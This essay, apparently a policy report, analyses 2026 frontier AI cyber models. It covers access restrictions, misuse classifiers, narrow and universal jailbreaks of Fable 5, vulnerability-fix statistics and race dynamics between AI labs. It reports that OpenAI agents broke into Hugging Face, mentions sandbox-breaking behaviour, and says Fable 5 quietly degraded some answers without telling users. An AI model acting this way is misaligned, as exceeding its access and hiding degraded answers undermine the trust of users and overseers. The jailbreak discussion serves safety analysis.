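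Identity checks should reduce the number of criminals who apply for access, because a criminal may not want to show a passport. The checks also make it easier to find whoever misuses the model. But they cannot reveal intentions, so a spy with a real job at a security firm might pass every check.

If the developer is stricter, defenders lose some of the help they need. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, its product head Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would go to a weaker model. Such limits affect exploit-building most, so defenders may be able to search for flaws but not confirm them.

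### Who was left out

Restricting access also affected organisations that had done nothing wrong. In April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned financial executives about Mythos Preview and encouraged banks to test it. JPMorganChase was already a launch partner, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also began testing. European banks without access were at a disadvantage, and the French company Mistral AI responded by starting to develop its own model. Excluding capable customers can therefore encourage another company to build the same capability. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, nevertheless praised Anthropic for limiting access.

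The banks still gained something from Glasswing. When a partner repairs Linux or a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, even without access to the model. But banks also run a lot of software they wrote themselves, and no outside partner was going to examine that.

Many open-source programs that large companies depend on are the work of a few volunteers. Anthropic let maintainers apply for access through a separate programme, but applying, running the model and sorting through its findings all take time. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which a volunteer can hardly do. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, and in October it began offering free scans to open-source projects that qualify. Nobody reviews the scan reports before they are sent, so maintainers still have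 to work out which findings are real.

At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company declined. US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the request and denied that the government was involved.

Many Chinese banks and power companies would meet Anthropic's stated test, which is that an attack on them could affect more than 100 million people. So the company also took politics into account, and its launch announcement had said that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The security argument for the refusal is strong, because a government could use the model to attack other countries as well as to protect its own. But the refusal did not keep such skills out of China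 for long, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months later.

### Schneier's objection

Ten days after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie criticised the arrangement in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They accept that it was sensible to start with the largest software makers, who could repair the most widely used programs, but object that a private company decided alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They argue that Anthropic has a limited staff and will overlook things, and that if it overlooks a flaw in a hospital's software, patients will suffer for a decision in which they had no say.

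Schneier and Lie also argue that language models work best on material like their training data, which includes a lot of popular open-source code. The models are probably weaker on software for medical devices, factories and regional banks. An attacker who knows such a system well could make up for the model's weakness, so Schneier and Lie want the specialists who defend these systems to have access too. They add that Anthropic gave the public too little information to judge its decision. The company reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of the severity ratings they checked, but did not report how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered the results.

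The best reply is that somebody had to choose quickly. In April no established public procedure existed for selecting partners, and creating one would have used up part of a short lead. Wider access would also have created more chances for misuse. One reader of Schneier's blog asked what would happen when professors started sharing the model with their graduate students. Willison thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, though he did not have access himself. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers exploits for nearly all important software.

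These are good arguments for restricting access, but they do not show that Anthropic chose the right partners or that it should keep choosing them alone. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the choice. Axios points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their models' hacking skills while keeping those skills away from criminals, and that security companies with access may be able to build products that others cannot match.

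Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. Since then the US government has gained a say in who gets access. But Anthropic did not name the 150 new partners it announced in June, so outsiders could not check whether they met its test. Publishing a full list might have helped thieves choose which companies to target, but an independent auditor could have checked the choices without publishing the names.

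## Releasing in stages and giving defenders a head start

When Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it hoped to offer Mythos-level models to all its users once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. Until then, the project's partners would repair their software, so that attackers would have fewer flaws to exploit when they got a similar model.

A staged release works only if software makers fix the flaws before attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. The safeguards on the public version also have to hold. If they fail, attackers can get the capability from the developer's own model, and its lead over rivals no longer gives defenders extra time.

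Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began. Axios pointed out that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. Anthropic made the release depend on its safeguards and announced no target for how many flaws its partners should fix first.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

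According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the difference between Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check conversations for possible misuse. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology classifiers.

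Anthropic prefers this to a refusal because a user with an innocent question still gets a useful answer. An attacker gets much less help. Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its runs on Irregular's simulated attacks, less than half the rate of Mythos 5.

The notice also shows attackers that a classifier has caught them, so they know to try something else. But hiding the switch would mislead honest users, and Anthropic was criticised when it did something similar. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5 gave worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic did not tell users it was doing this. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised this, and within two days Anthropic switched to a classifier for those questions too. Interconnects welcomed the change but thought the company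 had already damaged trust.

Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers, and most of the affected users were probably harmless. For example, if one session in 10,000 were malicious and 4% of sessions triggered a classifier, at most one in 400 flagged sessions would be malicious.

Anthropic later explained how it wanted the classifiers to treat different kinds of cyber request:

| Category | Examples | Intended response of Fable 5 |
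|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Test attacks, exploits, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, investigating break-ins | Allow |

The boundary between the two middle categories depends on other companies' models. As those models improve, Anthropic can let Fable find more kinds of flaws without giving attackers anything new.

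Anthropic knowingly blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A classifier sometimes rates a harmful request as less harmful than it is, and with a wide margin it will still block most of these requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model.

### Why Anthropic keeps records for 30 days

Because an attacker can spread an attack over many conversations, Anthropic stores all traffic with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud service. It searches the records for such attacks, new ways around its safeguards, and harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. The company says it does not train models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

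Some business customers objected because they were used to agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an alternative in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated checks look for misuse, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. Until this system is ready, eligible customers may use the model with no stored records, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still made that offer in November. So the company dropped a safeguard for some customers before it had a replacement. The risk may be small if those customers are large, well-known firms. But if a thief used a stolen login at one of them, Anthropic would have no records to search.

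### Narrow and universal bypasses

A bypass, or *jailbreak*, gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A *narrow* bypass works for one specific behaviour, while a *universal* bypass lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also describes minor bypasses, which work only on requests inside the safety margin.

The distinction between narrow and universal bypasses matters because a cyberattack takes several steps, such as exploring a network, exploiting a flaw and moving on to other machines. Suppose an attack has six steps, and each needs its own narrow bypass that takes 50 hours to find. The attacker needs 300 hours to find all six, and Anthropic may discover and close the first before the attacker finds the last. A universal bypass would cover all six steps.

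Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass in a bug bounty and found none, but 25 people could put in 1,000 hours in a working week. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests in single messages, some using one of 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and the model complied with none. UK AISI, however, made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief first test. This result deserves more weight than the other two, because determined attackers will have more time than UK AISI had and will not limit themselves to known techniques. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal bypasses. It aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

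Within days of the release, a hacker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers also found a bypass, getting Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their finding led the US government to impose export controls and Anthropic to suspend both models from 12 June to 1 July.

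Anthropic classed this bypass as minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a lot to gain from that result, but Amazon and the government could check it against the original report. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks ordinary coding requests more often.

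Part of the difficulty was that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a bypass. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a bypass that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. The bypass would have been serious when nobody else could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

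### What changed in versions 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets the public use it to search for vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits, carry out test attacks or scan programs without their source code still go to a weaker model. Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions by the cyber classifiers. It also improved the biology classifiers, which intervened 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions than when Fable 5 launched.

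Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing the classifiers blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than in 5.1. If the 5.1 and 5.2 cyber reductions apply to the same kind of use, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4). Opus 5 now answers flagged biology questions, but Opus 4.8 still answers flagged cyber questions. Because Fable has improved since June, a security worker whose question is flagged by mistake now loses more by getting Opus 4.8's answer instead.

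Fewer blocks could mean that the classifiers have become more accurate or that they let more harm through. Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. Two outside organisations and the testing company Gray Swan had tried to break the 5.1 safeguards, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" bypass. This is a weaker assurance than its report in June that nobody had found a universal bypass, because a universal bypass could rate below critical on the draft scale if it were secret and hard to use. UK AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model underlying 5.2 before release, but the claim about the safeguards in 5.2 comes from Anthropic itself.

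### What happened to the flaws

Large partners with their own engineers made quick progress. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. That was more than ten times as many as a similar scan with an older Claude model had found in Firefox 148. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious.

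Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Software makers often publish a vulnerability only when they have a fix, so the rise probably reflects many repairs as well as discoveries. Extra spending on searches may also explain part of the rise.

Repairs have gone much more slowly in open-source software. People have also confused several counts that cover different things:

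| What the count covers | Date in 2026 | Found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found through Glasswing | 22 May | over 10,000 | no total | no total |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, all severities | 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Patrick Garrity's analysis | September | over 26,000 | about 10% | under 1% |
| Anthropic's open-source dashboard | 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

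The figure of 10,000 comes from Anthropic. In May, Anthropic credited it to itself and about 50 partners, but in June it credited the partners alone, so it is unclear how much the figure overlaps with the open-source scan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that 6,202 of the scan's 23,019 issues were rated high or critical.

ThreatCluster's *Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck* includes a September analysis by Garrity, a security researcher. Garrity's total of 26,000 lies between Anthropic's two open-source counts, so it almost certainly covers open-source findings. The figures therefore don't show that the Glasswing partners had fixed under 1% of their 10,000 flaws. Nobody has published that share, and Mozilla's results suggest that it is much higher for some partners. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also mixed up the two sets of findings when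 it counted the 1,596 reported flaws as part of the 10,000. The 97 fixes were about 6% of the flaws reported to maintainers and 0.4% of everything the open-source scan had found.

Anthropic (2026) now publishes the open-source figures on a dashboard. By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them, but only 1.7% of all candidate flaws. Some candidates will turn out not to be flaws. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they had reviewed, but Anthropic prioritizes the most serious candidates, so the share of real flaws may be lower among the rest.

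Between 22 May and 2 November, the totals rose each day by roughly 91 candidate flaws, 21 reports to maintainers and 3 fixes. The comparison is rough because the November total includes flaws found by several Claude models, but that doesn't explain such a large gap between finding and fixing. People have to check the findings, write reports and repair the code. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, of which only 1,862 had reached maintainers. At three fixes a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the flaws already reported to them, even if Anthropic sent no more.

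Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been fixed and that the company expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Garrity had run into the same problem in an early count for the security firm VulnCheck, which could credit only 40 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic's researchers, and only one explicitly to Glasswing. The dashboard partly answers this criticism. For 7,349 findings, fewer than a fifth of the candidates, Anthropic has published a *hash*, a short code computed from the details that would change if they did. Once Anthropic reveals the details, outsiders can use the hash to check that it has not altered them.

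### What a delay of 63 days is worth

Suppose defenders find *N* flaws and fix a share *p* of them by the time attackers have a comparable model. The number left is

remaining flaws = *N*(1 − *p*).

If *N* is 10,000, attackers still have 9,900 flaws to look for when *p* is 1%, 5,000 when it is 50%, and 500 when it is 95%. Holding a model back helps only to the extent that it raises *p*, and a delay in which *p* rises by one percentage point removes just 100 flaws.

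The 63 days were more than enough for Firefox. Mozilla announced its 271 fixes two weeks after Glasswing began, so *p* was close to 100% for the flaws it had found. At three fixes a day, the open-source projects would fix about 200 flaws in 63 days, or less than 1% of what Anthropic's scan had found by May.

If Fable 5's safeguards held, its release gave attackers little, and defenders had until August, when the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Garrity's September figure, under 1% of 26,000 findings fixed, is therefore close to the *p* that matters for open-source software. The head start had hardly reduced the number of unfixed findings. More than 25,700 remained, though many were minor and attackers would still have had to find them.

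Waiting longer would not have helped much. At the pace since May, maintainers would need about 590 more days to have fixed half of the flaws reported by November, while rivals catch up in months. Adding people to check and repair the code would help more than further delay.

The formula also overstates the value of partial repairs, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Anthropic has reported about seven flaws per project on average. If each flaw had a 90% chance of being fixed, independently of the others, a project with seven would be fully repaired only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). In practice, maintainers often fix several flaws at once, so more projects would be fully repaired and more would be left with many flaws.

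A fix protects only the people who install it. Attackers can build exploits from a published fix, as researchers did with GLM-5.3, so quick repairs by Mozilla can even help them attack anyone who is slow to update.

*N* doesn't stay the same either. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in Mozilla's scans. Fixing everything one model can find gives little protection against attackers with a better one, so defenders need early access to each new generation.

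### What waiting costs

While a developer holds a model back, most defenders can't use it. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability available to only 200 organisations hardly helps the industry. Once everyone can check their own code, defenders can work as fast as attackers. This argument applies well to a company with private software that no Glasswing partner will ever examine, provided it has engineers to fix the flaws, but less well to open-source projects, which already have more findings than they can handle.

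The June release only partly gave Boehm what he wanted, because Fable 5 blocked many searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not open that use to the public until version 5.1, so defenders outside its access programmes waited up to 147 days rather than 63.

Delay also holds up work that has nothing to do with hacking. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic's protein designers said Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. These reports come from the developer and a customer, but even much smaller gains would add up across millions of users. Such gains are the best argument for using classifiers to withhold only the dangerous skills, so that the public can use the rest of the model while security workers and biologists wait.

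### Biology has no patch

Biologists had more to wait for, because Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was worried that well-funded groups might use the model for dangerous research, and it had found that models were getting better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell in a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

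A software maker that learns of a flaw can fix it and send every user the update, but scientists who learn that people have no immunity to some possible virus can't do anything similar. They can start work on a vaccine, a treatment or a test, and companies that make DNA to order can watch for the relevant sequences. But vaccines are slow to develop, and each may protect against only one virus or a few related ones. In the formula, *p* would stay close to zero through a delay of 63 days, or even a year.

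Publishing a weakness is also riskier in biology than in software. Software maintainers have to know about a flaw before they can repair it, and Log4Shell became less dangerous as more people learned to detect and fix it. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous would stay dangerous even if everyone knew it, though one more model that explained it might add little risk if other public models already did.

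So a delay in biology mainly gives the developer time to improve its safeguards and check who its users are. Anthropic is widening access this way. With the US government, it enrolled the first researchers in its Life Sciences Verification Program by September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply. For everyone else, the biology safeguards have to hold for as long as the model is available, because no round of repairs will make them unnecessary.

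## How rivalry changes a developer's caution

Safeguards take time and computing power that a developer could use for its next model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. A rival that skips the monitoring can put that computing power into research. A developer's caution therefore depends partly on how careful it expects its rivals to be and how much it would mind losing to them.

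### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

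A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity* towards the rival. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, and both know it. If B chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If a tie counts as a win for the leader, A can choose 0.7 and still win. Its lead of 0.3 lets it be 0.3 safer than B.

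But B can cut its safety to 0.3, which forces A down to 0.6, and so on. They stop at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. To overtake A, B would have to go just below *s*<sub>A</sub> − 0.3, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If B lets A win, B can expect *s*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *e*). So B has no reason to overtake as long as

*s*<sub>A</sub> − 0.3 ≤ *s*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *e*), which means *s*<sub>A</sub> ≤ 0.3/*e*.

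At full enmity, A can choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, A can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. If *e* is 0.3 or less, A can be completely safe. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but this calculation depends on B's. A can be careful if B would not take a large risk to beat it.

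### More teams and more knowledge

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. If *µ* is large, skill decides the race and skipping precautions gains a team little, so the risk is lower. If *µ* is 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill. The formulas in the paper then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
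|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, partly because it brings the best two closer together. The average gap between the top two is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. But extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

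Teams are safest when none of them knows its own position or its rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay in front. When enmity is low, though, it can be safer for teams to know every team's position than to know only their own, as the last two columns show.

AI developers in 2026 are somewhere between the bottom two rows. They can test one another's public models within days of release, but not those a company keeps private. More secrecy would not necessarily help. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it also makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

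### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only a rough idea of one another's capability and can't be sure their precautions will work. They may also dislike some rivals more than others. An American company, for example, might mind losing to a Chinese company much more than to another American one.

A larger difference is that the model describes a single race. In 2026 the leading companies release a new AI model every few months, so a company that loses one round can win the next, and one that causes an accident can lose customers or attract regulators. Precautions can also help a company compete. Good security protects its lead from thieves, for example, and some customers will pay for an AI model they can trust. These incentives should make real developers more careful than the teams in the theoretical model.

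The teams in the model suffer the full harm of a disaster and still take large risks. A real company might suffer only a small part of the harm it causes others, which would give it less reason to be careful. The percentages are not forecasts, and nobody knows how to convert a four-month lead into a value between 0 and 1. The model is useful because it shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still take hardly any precautions.

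### Anthropic's policy after the 2026 rewrite

A company can try to escape this pressure by promising to stop at a certain point, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023. Its policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of capability to the protections Anthropic would need to keep the risk acceptable.

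Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Its staff got access to an early Mythos Preview the same day, though a rewrite of that length must have begun well before. The version in force from 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change as a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately do worse than they would together. If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

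The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- being able to sabotage important work if the model is misaligned
- automating research, above all AI research

None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking, so the policy did not oblige Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even users and thieves backed by leading states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan involves a lot of work but does not include a promise to meet that standard. The company plans to log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security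 research and publish risk reports that outsiders have reviewed.

An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can match or exceed those measures. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

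The first of these commitments is close to the course the race model supports, since a leader would be using its lead to improve safety. But it won't apply often. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached it. And when rivals catch up on individual hacking tests within one to four months, a company will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

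Later models may be nearer the threshold, since METR estimated in October that their progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But a doubling counts only if it is plausibly due to AI doing the research and looks likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic had clarified in its July revision that the threshold would not be crossed if AI's help only made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

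In the appendix, Anthropic makes no promise about what it will do if a competitor has a comparable model with weak safeguards. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and in July the company wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so. If it goes ahead mainly because other companies' models already pose the risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve. Anthropic must also publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors', though it can redact sensitive details.

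### OpenAI's framework and its 2018 promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High threshold in cyberattack if, for example, it can run complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

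The framework also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. The conditions are better than nothing, especially the one requiring OpenAI to announce the change, because outsiders could then object. But keeping safeguards stronger than the rival's requires little if the rival has almost none. OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision, although the board can reverse it.

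OpenAI had promised much more in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI uses AGI to mean AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Charter's example of coming close was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model, a team that kept this promise would have zero enmity towards a careful rival, which would then be free to choose complete safety.

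OpenAI has not acted on the promise and is still competing with Anthropic and Google. The company did not mention the promise in its August 2026 statement on slowing down, nor did its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a September essay on the same subject. OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, so it can keep competing without openly breaking the promise.

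### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google did nothing to prevent it. Before releasing a model that has reached one, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The April revision added lower capability levels for significant but less severe harm. It also added a security standard called 2+, which is RAND's security level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google recommends 2+ for models that greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons, security level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI progress, and level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research.

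Google routinely considers rivals' safeguards when it assesses risk. If similar public models have few protections, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also lower its recommended security for the same reason. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to announce such a decision or to stay more protective than the rival. For models that automate AI research, however, it lists rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to relax its security but not its other safeguards. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but found that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

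| Framework | If a rival's similar model has weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | No promise to delay | If this is a main reason to go ahead, publish a comparison and get approval from the board and trust |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | May lower its requirements | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful overall risk, stay above the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | May count its own release as adding less risk | Internal reviewers must accept the remaining risk |

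A good argument for considering what rivals have released is that blocking help attackers can get elsewhere mostly inconveniences honest users. Anthropic already loosens Fable's cyber filters partly for this reason.

Open-weight models usually have the weakest safeguards at the frontier, because their developers can't enforce any. When GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in August, it gave every company with a similar model a reason to be less cautious. And if five companies each decide that their own release adds only a little risk, attackers have five more models to search for a bypass, and no company has to account for the combined risk.

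### What OpenAI did when it might have reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a coming model, Astra, reaching its Critical threshold for cyber capability. It had already tightened security on its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also required the strictest security for all work involving Astra, and much of that work had to wait for new systems.

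OpenAI gave up a lot to take this precaution while rivals were close behind, which the race model would not predict. The halt was only partial, because Astra training that met the new standard continued. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on whether failing to rule out a Critical capability counts as reaching it, and on whether the new controls were the standard that the framework had left unspecified. In August, the company promised to revise the framework.

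The restrictions also slowed OpenAI less than they slowed Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week the computing power assigned to Astra models fell by 59.2%, but other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. Together with the 17.2% rise in the other models' share of the work, this implies that total use fell by only about 2%. If a company can redirect its chips within a week, a rule that covers one model may do little to slow the company.

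### Whether a careful company should stay in the race

Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful developer pauses alone, it loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist similarly writes that the company pursued scale because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world.

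Pachocki adds that progress in safety has often come from progress in capability. For example, researchers could check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour only after building models that reason in writing. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, though he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

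Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian governments would carry on, and that nobody has a convincing way to make them stop.

Critics reply that this reasoning can justify almost anything a company wants to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. Karnofsky may be right that rules written in 2023 suited the models of 2026 poorly. But a promise that a company gives up when competition makes it hard to keep does little to reassure competitors, who need to know what the company will do in that situation.

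In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. The companies might have to slow down if many left at once, but if only a few leave, they lose the people most likely to notice and report a problem. Even so, Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had shown that one departure can draw a lot of public attention.

The race model supports parts of both arguments. Another strong team usually narrows the gap at the front and so reduces the leader's safety. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level would be only 0.1, but it would rise to 0.3 if the second team left. It would also rise to 0.3 if the second team stayed but refused to take risks to win, because the leader would then only have to stay ahead of the third.

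A careful company makes the race less safe only if it would cut its own precautions when it fell behind. OpenAI and Anthropic each argue that they need to be at the frontier to make it safer. Each assumes that it would be more careful than whoever took its place, though at most one of them can be more careful than the other.

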